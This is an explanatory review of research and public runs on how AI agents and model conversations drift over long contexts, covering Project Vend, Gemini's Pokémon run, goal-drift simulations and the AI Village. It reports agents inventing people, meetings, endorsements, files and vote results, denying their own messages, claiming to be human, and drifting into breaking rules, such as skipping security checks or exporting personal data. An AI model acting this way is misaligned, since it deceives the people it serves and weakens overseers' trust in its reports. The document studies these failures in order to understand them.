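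Whether the bliss state has gone depends on how it is defined. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports it in Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't reach it. The paper's category included any convergence on meditative language or symbols, while Anthropic's narrower category covered all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. The paper also used only five conversations per model.

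Conversations between two models don't always end in spiritual talk. According to the Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, GPT-5.2 tends to start designing things. In one conversation, two copies drew up successive versions of a "Growth Contract", a career-planning form, and then asked each other for job details that neither had.

### How one model pulls another

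These observations mostly concern copies of the same model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) also covers conversations between different models. It reports 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as zoos and the death penalty. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. Each model debated a copy of itself, and most also debated several other models.

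The researchers converted every reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. The result reflected manner and framing more than subject, so the experiment measured drift in style and argument rather than how far a debate had strayed from its topic. The embeddings of replies from different models began close together and moved apart over the turns.

Ko and Geiping's main evidence that each model has its own end region is a separation score, which is above 1 for every model. This is weaker than it sounds. Expanding their formula gives

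score = 1 + (rival's spread + squared distance between centres) / own spread

where spread is the average squared distance of a model's final replies from their centre. The score can't fall below 1, and two models with identical final replies would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2. The controls are more convincing. When the researchers removed the assigned sides, the models still moved towards different regions, and selected debates repeated with different random choices ended in similar places. The regions were broad, though. For five of the eight models, the final replies on different topics were further apart than the first ones.

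To measure influence, let a be the embedding where model A ends up when debating itself, b the same for model B, and m the place where A ends up when debating B. Then

pull = (m − a) · (b − a) / ‖b − a‖²

A pull of 0 means B didn't move A towards B's usual ending, and a pull of 1 means A moved all the way there. Claude Haiku moved least, with an average pull of 0.27, and every partner moved towards it more than it moved towards them. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but its only partner in the published pairings was GPT-4o mini, another small OpenAI model.

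Debating each other brought two models' endings 24% closer together on average. Most models also moved a long way sideways, to endings that don't lie between the two usual ones.

Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more than when they talked to copies of themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners use more flattery. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral opinions whichever side they had to argue, while Grok stayed strongly supportive.

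### Why conversations settle

One explanation is that each model picks up the other's style and slightly exaggerates it. Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) compares this to having an AI copy an image repeatedly, so that a small bias grows with each copy. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as effusive as the opening message. Ko and Geiping found evidence that models pick up each other's style, but they didn't measure whether each reply exaggerates the last.

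Another explanation is that training rewards agreeable answers, so neither model objects or changes direction. A third is that nothing new enters the conversation, leaving the models to rework what they have already said.

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for telling these apart in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. For each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, they had three copies talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning stayed close to where it started. The last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 from the first ten, on a scale where 0 means the same meaning.

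Kong and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but the conversations were already narrow in the early rounds, and their variety fell by only 0.02 by the late rounds on a measure with a maximum of 1. Reddit discussions on matched topics scored 0.31 higher than the models' conversations on a similar measure, although Reddit users can bring in outside news and experience.

They then tried 13 kinds of change, and none reliably broadened the range of the conversations. Mixing different models didn't help, nor did using "uncensored" models that refuse less, or suppressing agreeableness inside Llama-3-8B, which cut its bias towards compliance by 58%. Training a model to be more varied made separate conversations differ, but only because each one repeated different nonsense.

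Agreeableness therefore doesn't seem necessary for a conversation to get stuck. Maiti and colleagues' loops also suggest this, since they occurred in base models, which have had no training on human approval. Agreeableness could still affect how a conversation ends. Anthropic's changes from one Claude generation to the next altered the ending from bliss to emoji to endless goodbyes, but many conversations still became repetitive.

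Meaning also levelled off in much the same way when Kong and colleagues had one model continue from its own output, without a partner. They suggest that the cause lies in how models use earlier text. Parts of a model called induction heads find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and promote whatever came next. In Llama-3-8B, the earlier continuation was the model's top prediction in 61% of 759 such cases. A phrase that has appeared often is therefore more likely to appear again.

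The lack of new information is harder to test. Inserting random material every 30 rounds didn't widen Kong and colleagues' conversations, but random material may not have the same effect as a useful fact or a real task. In some conversations Anthropic observed, copies of Claude began by inventing a small project, but it faded within a few turns. This suggests that a task has to come from outside to hold a conversation together, though Anthropic didn't run the comparison needed to show it.

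### When a model drifts out of character

The subject of a conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026), whose team included Anthropic researchers, introduced a way to measure how far a model has moved from its usual character as a helpful assistant. The team recorded the internal activity of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, while they played up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. For each model, the researchers subtracted the average activity for these characters from its activity when behaving normally. This gave a direction inside the model, the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model is at that point.

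The team then had other models play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed within their normal range when helping with code or writing. They drifted well outside it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user. Coding may not keep a model within that range indefinitely, since *ContextEcho* found changes in manner in far longer coding sessions.

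The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model that is out of character can therefore return to its normal range if the user asks for something ordinary. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of insider information and answered unethical questions. After several requests for plain explanations, it returned to its normal range and then refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport.

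This may help explain Opus 4's conversations. They turned to consciousness, one of the subjects that caused the most drift in the other models, and neither copy was likely to interrupt with a practical task. However, nobody has published Opus 4's position on such an axis.

Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit the drift. With h for the model's internal activity, v for the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ for a minimum position, they replaced h with

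h + (τ − h · v) × v

whenever h · v fell below τ. This moves the model back to the minimum and otherwise leaves it alone. On prompts designed to draw out a harmful character, it cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

### Does drift make models less accurate?

Most of these experiments measured topic, style or repetition and didn't check whether the models' statements were true. A conversation can wander from train stations to coffee shops, or turn into an exchange of emoji, without either model saying anything false.

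Drift overlaps most clearly with hallucination in what models claim about themselves. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen away from the assistant end of the axis and told it to act as an economist, it said it was born in São Paulo. Without the push, it said that Alibaba had developed it. This shows that moving the model along the axis affects such false claims, but the researchers had altered its activity artificially. An agent running a shop, described in the next section, claimed to be human without any such intervention.

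Drift and unsupported claims also appeared together in a few ordinary-looking conversations. As Llama drifted, it told a simulated user "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", although it had no record of other users to compare them with. Qwen told another simulated user, whose family was worried about their beliefs, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the team replayed that conversation with Qwen's drift limited, it responded more cautiously, which suggests the drift contributed to its original reply. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

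Drift can also accompany better behaviour. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished two-model conversations in the context and then sent harmful requests. Every model with room to improve gave safe answers more often than it did without the conversation, and the gains were largest after conversations that had reached the bliss state. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, so the spiritual content may not be the reason. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the direction of drift matters as well as its size. In their tests, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

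After talking to their copies, the models also agreed more often that truth is relative and that nature is conscious. These are philosophical positions, so the change isn't a factual error, but a model that treats truth as relative might also answer factual questions differently. Researchers could test this by asking the same factual questions after a long conversation and in an empty context, as Lopez-Sola and colleagues did with questions about beliefs.

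## Single agents on long runs: a shop and a video game

In two public runs from 2025, one in a shop and one in a video game, agents held on to false statements for hours despite feedback from outside. A shopkeeper gets orders, payments and complaints, and a player sees the game change after every move. This feedback should make errors easier to notice than when models talk only to each other and receive no new information.

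### A month of shopkeeping

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked it and posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, change prices, request physical help and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. The shop's full history was too long for the agent's context, so it had tools for keeping notes, such as records of cash balances. Claudius was told in its instructions that it was "a digital agent" and that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for an hourly fee.

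Some of the agent's mistakes were hallucinations. For a time, it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. Others were bad decisions, such as ignoring an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Corrections didn't always last. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

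### 31 March to 1 April

On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with the company in person. It then began to write as if it were human.

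The next morning it promised to deliver products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything. The agent then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

The agent eventually noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting that never happened, in which Anthropic security supposedly told it that it had been modified to believe it was human for April Fool's Day. The agent gave this explanation to employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

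Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. It acknowledges that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive. For instance, the agent's instructions had described email, but the agent had discovered that it was communicating through Slack. The discovery may have given it some reason to distrust what people told it, but nobody has shown that this caused the confusion.

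The order of events resembles the snowballing that Zhang, Press and colleagues found, in which models defended a wrong answer with more false claims. A plausible but untested explanation is that the claim to have signed a contract in person, which implies having a body, made the later claims a more natural continuation of the text.

The agent kept making false claims after people told it directly that Sarah didn't exist and that it couldn't wear a blazer, so lack of correction can't explain the episode. It recovered only after inventing a meeting that explained the earlier claims away. The invented meeting was in the notes, so the agent could read about it again later.

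### What improved in phase two

Anthropic's follow-up, also called *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It became rare for the shop to lose money on a week's sales.

Anthropic counts required checks among the most effective changes. Before giving a quote for a new product, the agent had to look up the price and delivery time instead of guessing. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. The model could have done this research without the rule, so access to evidence evidently wasn't enough.

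A second agent, "Seymour Cash", acted as manager and set sales targets. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. The manager refused more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. The two also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", much like the conversing copies of Claude described earlier, until firmer instructions largely stopped these exchanges. A third agent, which designed and sold branded merchandise, did better, partly because its role was clearly separate.

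It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept altering the set-up with no clear boundary between phases, and employees gradually grew tired of pressing for discounts.

People still had to step in, but an agent that readily accepts what people tell it is easier to mislead as well as to correct. The manager was ready to agree a fixed price for a January delivery of onions, but cancelled the plan when an employee explained that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper, however, accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted on a name for the manager, and ended up announcing that a member of staff was the shop's elected CEO.

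By June 2026, Andon Labs had expanded to whole shops and cafés run by agents, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). At its San Francisco store, an agent interviewed and hired two full-time workers.

### An item from the wrong game

On 28 March 2025 Joel Zhang, a software developer unaffiliated with Google, began livestreaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the Game Boy game *Pokémon Blue*. Google later analysed the run in its technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

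In *Pokémon Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the remakes, *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, he wants TEA, an item that doesn't exist in *Blue*. Gemini several times relied on what it had learned about the remakes and treated the TEA as necessary, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

The agent's memory made such errors hard to remove. Gemini kept a list of three main goals and several smaller ones in its context. Every 100 turns it replaced its recent history with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. Suppose it adds "find the TEA" to the goals. On the next turn it reads the goal and searches another building, and that search becomes part of the history. The next summary may record that the player is looking for the TEA but leave out the passage where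 the idea first came up. The guess would then appear in several places and look like an established fact. If it were deleted from the goals, it would still be in the summary, and the model could add it to the goals again.

Google calls this "context poisoning" and reports that it could take a very long time to undo. It also led to odd plans. Gemini repeatedly tried to make a guard move by walking in and out of a house, and sometimes deliberately let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would send it back to a healing centre.

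Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini acted as a checker, reviewing the play and trying to point out hallucinations. But it had the same context as the first copy, including any false goals. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Joel Zhang's page about the project, adds that the checker's advice on what to do next came from the model's memory of the game and was often wrong. Google lists the checker as one source of the fixations. This fits the earlier finding by Lu, Teehan and colleagues that models gain least from checking their own answers, and the shop's manager had the same weakness.

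### What changed between the two runs

Gemini finished the game on 2 May. Joel Zhang then started again with a fixed set-up and an empty memory.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| Tools and prompts | Changed during play | Fixed |
| Developer interventions | Occasional | None |
| Told to play as a newcomer | No | Yes |
| Attempts needed in the Safari Zone | 17 | 5 |
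| Time to finish | 813 hours | 406.5 hours |

For the second run, Gemini was told to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game's events and the locations of items and Pokémon. Google judges that this worked at least partly, since the model avoided several hallucinations that came from other Pokémon games. The instruction may also have slowed the model down in a few important places by keeping it from using correct knowledge. The second run took half as long even though it included an optional dungeon, but the model and tools had also changed, so the speedup can't be credited to the instruction alone.

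Both runs also provide evidence that errors don't have to build up until an agent fails. Gemini pursued goals over hundreds of hours and won the game twice. After losing to one opponent, it spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon for the rematch, which it won. Software recorded the map directly from the game's memory, so the model couldn't overwrite the map with a false version even if its summaries became confused.

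Later models have done better still. In a race through *Pokémon Crystal*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned only four of the 16 badges when Gemini 3 Pro finished the game, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"*.

### Why feedback didn't correct the agents sooner

The game's feedback was accurate but ambiguous. No on-screen message indicated that the TEA didn't exist, and the guard kept blocking the way, as he would if the TEA were real and the player hadn't found it yet.

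A calculation with made-up numbers shows how slowly a failed search should change anyone's mind. Suppose a player is 90% sure that an item exists and that, if it does, it is equally likely to be in any of 20 places. After searching k places without success, the probability that it exists is

0.9 × (1 − k/20) / (0.9 × (1 − k/20) + 0.1)

This is still 82% after ten places and falls below 50% only at the eighteenth. Even a perfect reasoner that started with so much misplaced confidence would therefore search for a long time. An agent that summarises its history could take longer, because if a summary keeps the goal but drops the list of places already searched, k goes back to zero.

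The shop's ordinary feedback was even less specific. A falling bank balance shows that something is wrong, but not which statement or decision to change. The invented conversation with Sarah wouldn't have affected the balance, so only a person or a reliable record of messages could have exposed it. When a person did, the agent still claimed the conversation had happened.

The two agents needed different remedies. A list of the items in *Pokémon Blue* would have given Gemini a clear signal that its goal was impossible. The shopkeeper had a clear signal but didn't act on it. A rule requiring it to find the original message before mentioning a past conversation might have helped, as the required price checks did later.

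### What a single episode can't show

Neither run had a control, which would have been a second copy of the agent facing the same events with one thing changed. Anthropic can't find out whether the shopkeeper would have claimed to be human if nobody had challenged it about Sarah, because no one can reproduce the customers and their messages exactly.

A single episode also gives only a rough estimate of how often such episodes happen. If they happen at random, seeing one in a month is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one every 40 months to five or six a month (a 95% confidence interval). That range assumes the month was typical, but people are more likely to publicise a run in which something strange happened. The results also reflect the whole system, not only the model. An experimenter who ran three models on *Pokémon Red* reports in *Research Notes* that performance depends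 heavily on the tools and software around them.

### Goal drift under controlled conditions

A simulation avoids some of these problems because researchers can run it many times and change one thing at a time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues used one in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) to study goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. Each agent managed investments for a fictional firm and was told either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The profitable companies were also the polluting ones, so an agent couldn't do both. News stories and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

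The main score was

drift = share of budget invested as instructed without pressure − the same share in the test run

so an agent that fell from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. The researchers tested four models, with 20 runs in each condition. After 30 rounds of pressure, agents with a plainly worded profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with an emissions goal between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling an agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other one nearly eliminated the drift.

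Pressure worked best when it appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, as with the argument that higher profits would help a pension fund. This fits Anthropic's suspicion that the same training made its shopkeeper too generous with discounts.

In a harder test, agents first pursued profit for 2 to 64 rounds and then had to switch to cutting emissions. Drift grew with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but after 64 rounds with added pressure it often failed to sell those it already held, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of inaction.

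To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main problem. When they cleared the context but left the agent its investments, drift no longer rose with the length of the first phase. The agents seem to have been copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. A further test, which filled the history with nonsense replies, also suggested this, though most of its correlations weren't statistically significant. Google noticed something similar in the Pokémon run, where Gemini tended to repeat old actions once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens.

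### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the stronger wording, they found almost no drift in any of the models over 30 rounds. They also changed the score to reflect what an agent held at the time, so the score could return to zero if the agent corrected itself.

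The new models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. When models instead inherited a 32-round goal-switching history, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell the unsuitable stocks that GPT-4o mini had left them.

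Some of this apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when told in the prompt that the budget included stocks it already held. Inherited drift was also weaker in a second simulation, where agents prioritised patients in a hospital queue. Their instructions put insured patients first, but the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Most models went back to following the instructions after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments. Here "drift" meant treating the sickest patients first, so a low drift score reflects obedience rather than good judgement.

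Coding agents can drift in the same way under pressure from the files they work on. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), three models completed 12 programming tasks in a row under a fixed rule, and the code contained comments in favor of breaking it. One rule was to skip a repeated security check to save time. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking this rule in all ten runs, but it rarely broke the opposite rule, which required the check. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed both.

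The direction of drift depended on the model as well as the rule. When the instructions called for raw user data, comments about privacy led GPT-5 mini and Haiku to anonymise it. Grok drifted the other way. After comments arguing that the full data was more useful, it exported personal records it had been instructed to anonymise.

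## Agents that keep their own memory files: the AI Village

Gemini's belief in the TEA stayed in one agent's notes. In the AI Village, which the research group AI Digest has run since April 2025, agents keep their own notes and read each other's messages all day, so one agent's mistake can end up in several memory files. The agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, and pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity or selling merchandise.

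### What an agent remembers

Each agent has a computer, an email account, internet access and a group chat with the other agents. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, software sends the model a prompt containing its goal, its memory file and the most recent events. The model chooses one action, such as a click or a chat message. The software carries it out, and the cycle repeats. Every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to add whatever it chooses to keep to the end of its memory file, and the agent then starts a new session. When the file gets too long, the agent rewrites it to be shorter.

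An agent's memory file carries over from one goal to the next, so the agent may still rely on a sentence it wrote months earlier. It can check what happened by asking another model, which reads the chat transcript for the relevant dates. But Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, found in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents wrote exhaustive records and then failed to go back to them.

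### From rejection to endorsement

In autumn 2025 the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and four Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* traces what happened next through the agents' messages, emails and memory files.

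Two representatives of Heifer wrote separately to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the tool down. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that since Heifer had replied, the charity must have reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, calling this "social proof". In later emails it wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable. It also told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the pages loaded, but the OpenAI agent o3 had run that test.

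Sonnet 4.5 had started with a bad inference from a real email, but the other agents then made bigger claims that had no basis. Claude Haiku 4.5 said that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 said that Heifer had pointed out its potential for addiction recovery programmes. According to a message that Kozobarich quotes, Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

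Opus 4.1 at first correctly understood the rejection it received. Its memory file recorded both that rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. Over dozens of emails, its claims still grew until it wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Forgetting can't explain the error, because Opus 4.1 saw the memory file at every step. Plausibly, an agent writing a persuasive email would use an endorsement and leave out a rejection, and nothing in the set-up made it compare the two notes.

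### Emails that started out accurate

The same four agents also promoted a daily puzzle game, modelled on *The New York Times*' Connections, to games journalists and podcast hosts. This time they had no false claim from another agent to copy, and their emails mostly began accurately. After about five to ten emails, they started making things up. Haiku wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game, and Opus wrote that many teachers were using it as a warm-up activity. Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials and user numbers, and its visible reasoning contained only a note that growth figures would demonstrate relevance. Sonnet 4.5 made things up from the start, claiming to have followed one games channel "for years".

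Drift can therefore begin without a false memory. The cause may be snowballing, with one exaggerated email leading to the next. To test this, researchers could clear an agent's context and notes before its twentieth email and see whether its emails became accurate again, but nobody has done so.

Over two weeks, the four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails across both campaigns, most of them containing false claims. They had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

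Other models sent far fewer emails. GPT-5 sent seven and made similar false claims about Heifer and other endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and o3 sent none. Gemini's record is encouraging, but seven emails is a small sample. A model that made false claims in 35% of its emails would still have about a 5% chance of sending seven truthful ones in a row, and the Claude agents often sent that many before making a false claim.

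It is hard to say whether any of this was lying. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the Claude agents' reasoning. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes a later review of 109,000 reasoning summaries from the Village. It found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. Summaries can leave things out, so the true number may be higher.

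### Placeholders that lose their labels

A false entry in memory can also start as a harmless placeholder. When o3 got stuck while creating a Twitter account, it proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. For a personal website, it made up a person called Alex Doe. An agent shortening its memory file may keep such data but drop the label marking it as a placeholder. Tekofsky thinks this is probably how o3 began treating invented data as real, and reports that no other agent had the habit, but gives no counts.

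A label lost in this way doesn't come back. If each rewrite had a 10% chance of dropping it, the label would more likely than not be gone after seven rewrites, and nothing left in the file would indicate that the data was invented. (AgingBench, a later case, measures what repeated summarising loses.)

### Two missing files

In June 2025 the agents were organising an event in a San Francisco park to celebrate a story they had written, and o3 referred to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 told Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up, and Sonnet took this as an instruction to create an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", whose name then supported the false claim. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 also reported hashes (codes calculated from a file's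 contents) for files that didn't exist.

All four agents searched for the list for four days, although several people repeatedly told them that it had never existed. An organiser, correcting a similar belief about lost replies to the sign-up form, explained that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and collected the addresses of the agents and the help desk. The agents finally accepted that the list had never existed. Opus checked the sign-up form and found eight real replies. The event drew 23 people.

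In August, o3 could not find a spreadsheet called the "Environment Matrix". The agents asked the organisers for help, who replied that it had never existed. The agents took this as gaslighting. According to AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, another summary by Sonnet 4.5, o3 then started a new version for the team to fill in from memory.

In Kozobarich's account, what appears to be the same episode was a hallucination. Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote approvingly in a history of the Village that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". Kozobarich objects that the agents' logs proved only that they had searched for a document, not that it existed.

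But the spreadsheet did exist. Tekofsky admits in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* that the organisers were wrong and explains that o3 had forgotten to name the file. Two AI Digest records support this. *Holiday* describes o3 making an environment matrix of browser settings on 15 August, the Village's 136th day, and *o3* describes the agent searching for a document from that date.

Kozobarich's objection is still sound, because the agents would have remembered the search the same way if there had been no file. But an agent that deferred to the organisers would have replaced a true memory with a false one. A complete list of the files o3 had created would have settled both disputes.

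### Why corrections don't last

Agents in the Village store corrections in their memory files like any other entry. Gemini 2.5 Pro often missed the button it was trying to click and recorded the miss as a fault in the computer. Tekofsky points out that if a person then explains that the computer is fine, the explanation is one line in a file that also contains 38 reports of faults. Those reports all come from the same misdiagnosis, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. An agent summarising the file can easily miss this, and may keep the fault reports and drop the explanation.

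An agent can also distort a correction when recording it in memory. Kozobarich describes a game in which agents had to catch saboteurs among themselves. They voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had technical trouble. The next day an organiser confirmed that the trouble had been real. The agents let the vote stand, and one recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

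In the same game, Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted the others were confusing its private memory with the chat, and its denial prevailed. Some agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt the evidence. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

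Agents can also give trivial messages too much weight. When a stranger sent Opus 4.5 a line of Yeats and hinted that the line would soon be important, the agent saved it under a heading marked "CRITICAL", according to the post *The Best Lack All Conviction*.

Corrections to a memory file would work better if each entry recorded who supplied it and on what evidence, and if agents that accepted a correction also marked every entry it contradicted. The Environment Matrix shows that the evidence matters as much as the person's authority. Agents can sometimes supply the evidence themselves. When o3 announced invented results of a vote on whether it should stay in charge, Sonnet 3.7 checked the actual count and found nine of 13 votes against. o3 then gave up the position.

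### A controlled test of false group memories

The Village record can't show how often a group persuades a model to abandon something it knows, because nobody tested what each agent knew beforehand. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) did test what models knew beforehand, using 13 models and ManBench, a benchmark of 4,838 multiple-choice questions.

A model first answers each question alone. It then reads a discussion in which other agents, instructed to be wrong, support a plausible false answer, and it answers again. The main measure is

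shift rate = right answers that became wrong after the discussion / right answers given alone

In the simpler version, the other agents agree with one another and offer false evidence. In the other version, they play five roles: one proposes the false answer, one invents supporting details, one stresses that everybody agrees, one poses as an expert, and one doubts the answer at first but then accepts it. To test memory, the researchers condense the discussion into a short summary and give the model only that summary when they ask the question again.

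| Model | Simple agreement | Simple agreement, from memory | Five roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3% | 34.4% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 85.1% | 99.5% |

The table leaves out the five-role discussion recalled from memory because the published figures for it conflict. GPT-5 supposedly lost only 1.67% of its right answers in that discussion, yet its error rate rose from 17.63% to 39.33%.

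On general-knowledge questions, the models got only 9.4% wrong on their own, but they abandoned 48% of their right answers when the other agents simply agreed on a wrong one. In the five-role version, this effect peaked with a group of six. With nine or more agents, the models made fewer errors than they did alone, perhaps because such a coordinated group seemed suspicious.

With simple agreement, the memory step reduced the shift rate in 12 of the 13 models, but in the Village false claims stayed in memory for weeks. One likely reason is that ManBench asks about facts a model may have learned in training, so the model can use that knowledge once the summary has dropped the persuasive details. A Village agent can't have learned in training how Heifer replied to an email, so it depends on its notes.

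When the researchers told GPT-4o to settle on its own answer first and justify any change, its shift rate in the five-role version fell from 56% to 17%. Across all the defences they tried, the average reduction was 74%.

But a model can also become too resistant to other agents' claims. The researchers trained Llama on examples of resisting false claims, which cut its shift rate in the five-role version from 99.5% to 18.2%. But when the other agents supported the right answer, the trained model abandoned 38.5% of the right answers it had given alone. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced that to 1.1%, while the shift rate towards false answers rose only to 21.5%.

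ManBench's main tests exaggerate the danger in one respect, because the other agents are always wrong, whereas real colleagues are sometimes right. Ignoring the other agents is therefore always the best policy in these tests. The questions are also multiple choice, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Do newer agents do better?

The Village is poorly suited to comparing models. Tekofsky calls its events existence proofs, meaning they show what can happen but not how often. Each model usually has only one copy, with one memory file, so nobody can tell whether Gemini's despair over broken buttons came from the model or from its notes. The agents also influence each other, and observers picked out the best-known episodes. Researchers could now count errors more systematically, since AI Digest's *Request access to the AI Village dataset* offers a nearly complete record of events alongside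 the agents' memories.

Subject to those limits, the record suggests improvement. Tekofsky reports that agents from late 2025 tended to be more truthful and stayed on task longer than those from early 2025. Unlike o3, GPT-5.2 had not invented resources such as a phone or a budget. AI Digest's *Each agent* reports that in December 2025 the agents were again documenting supposed computer bugs, but moved on to useful work after an organiser told them most of the bugs were their own mistakes.

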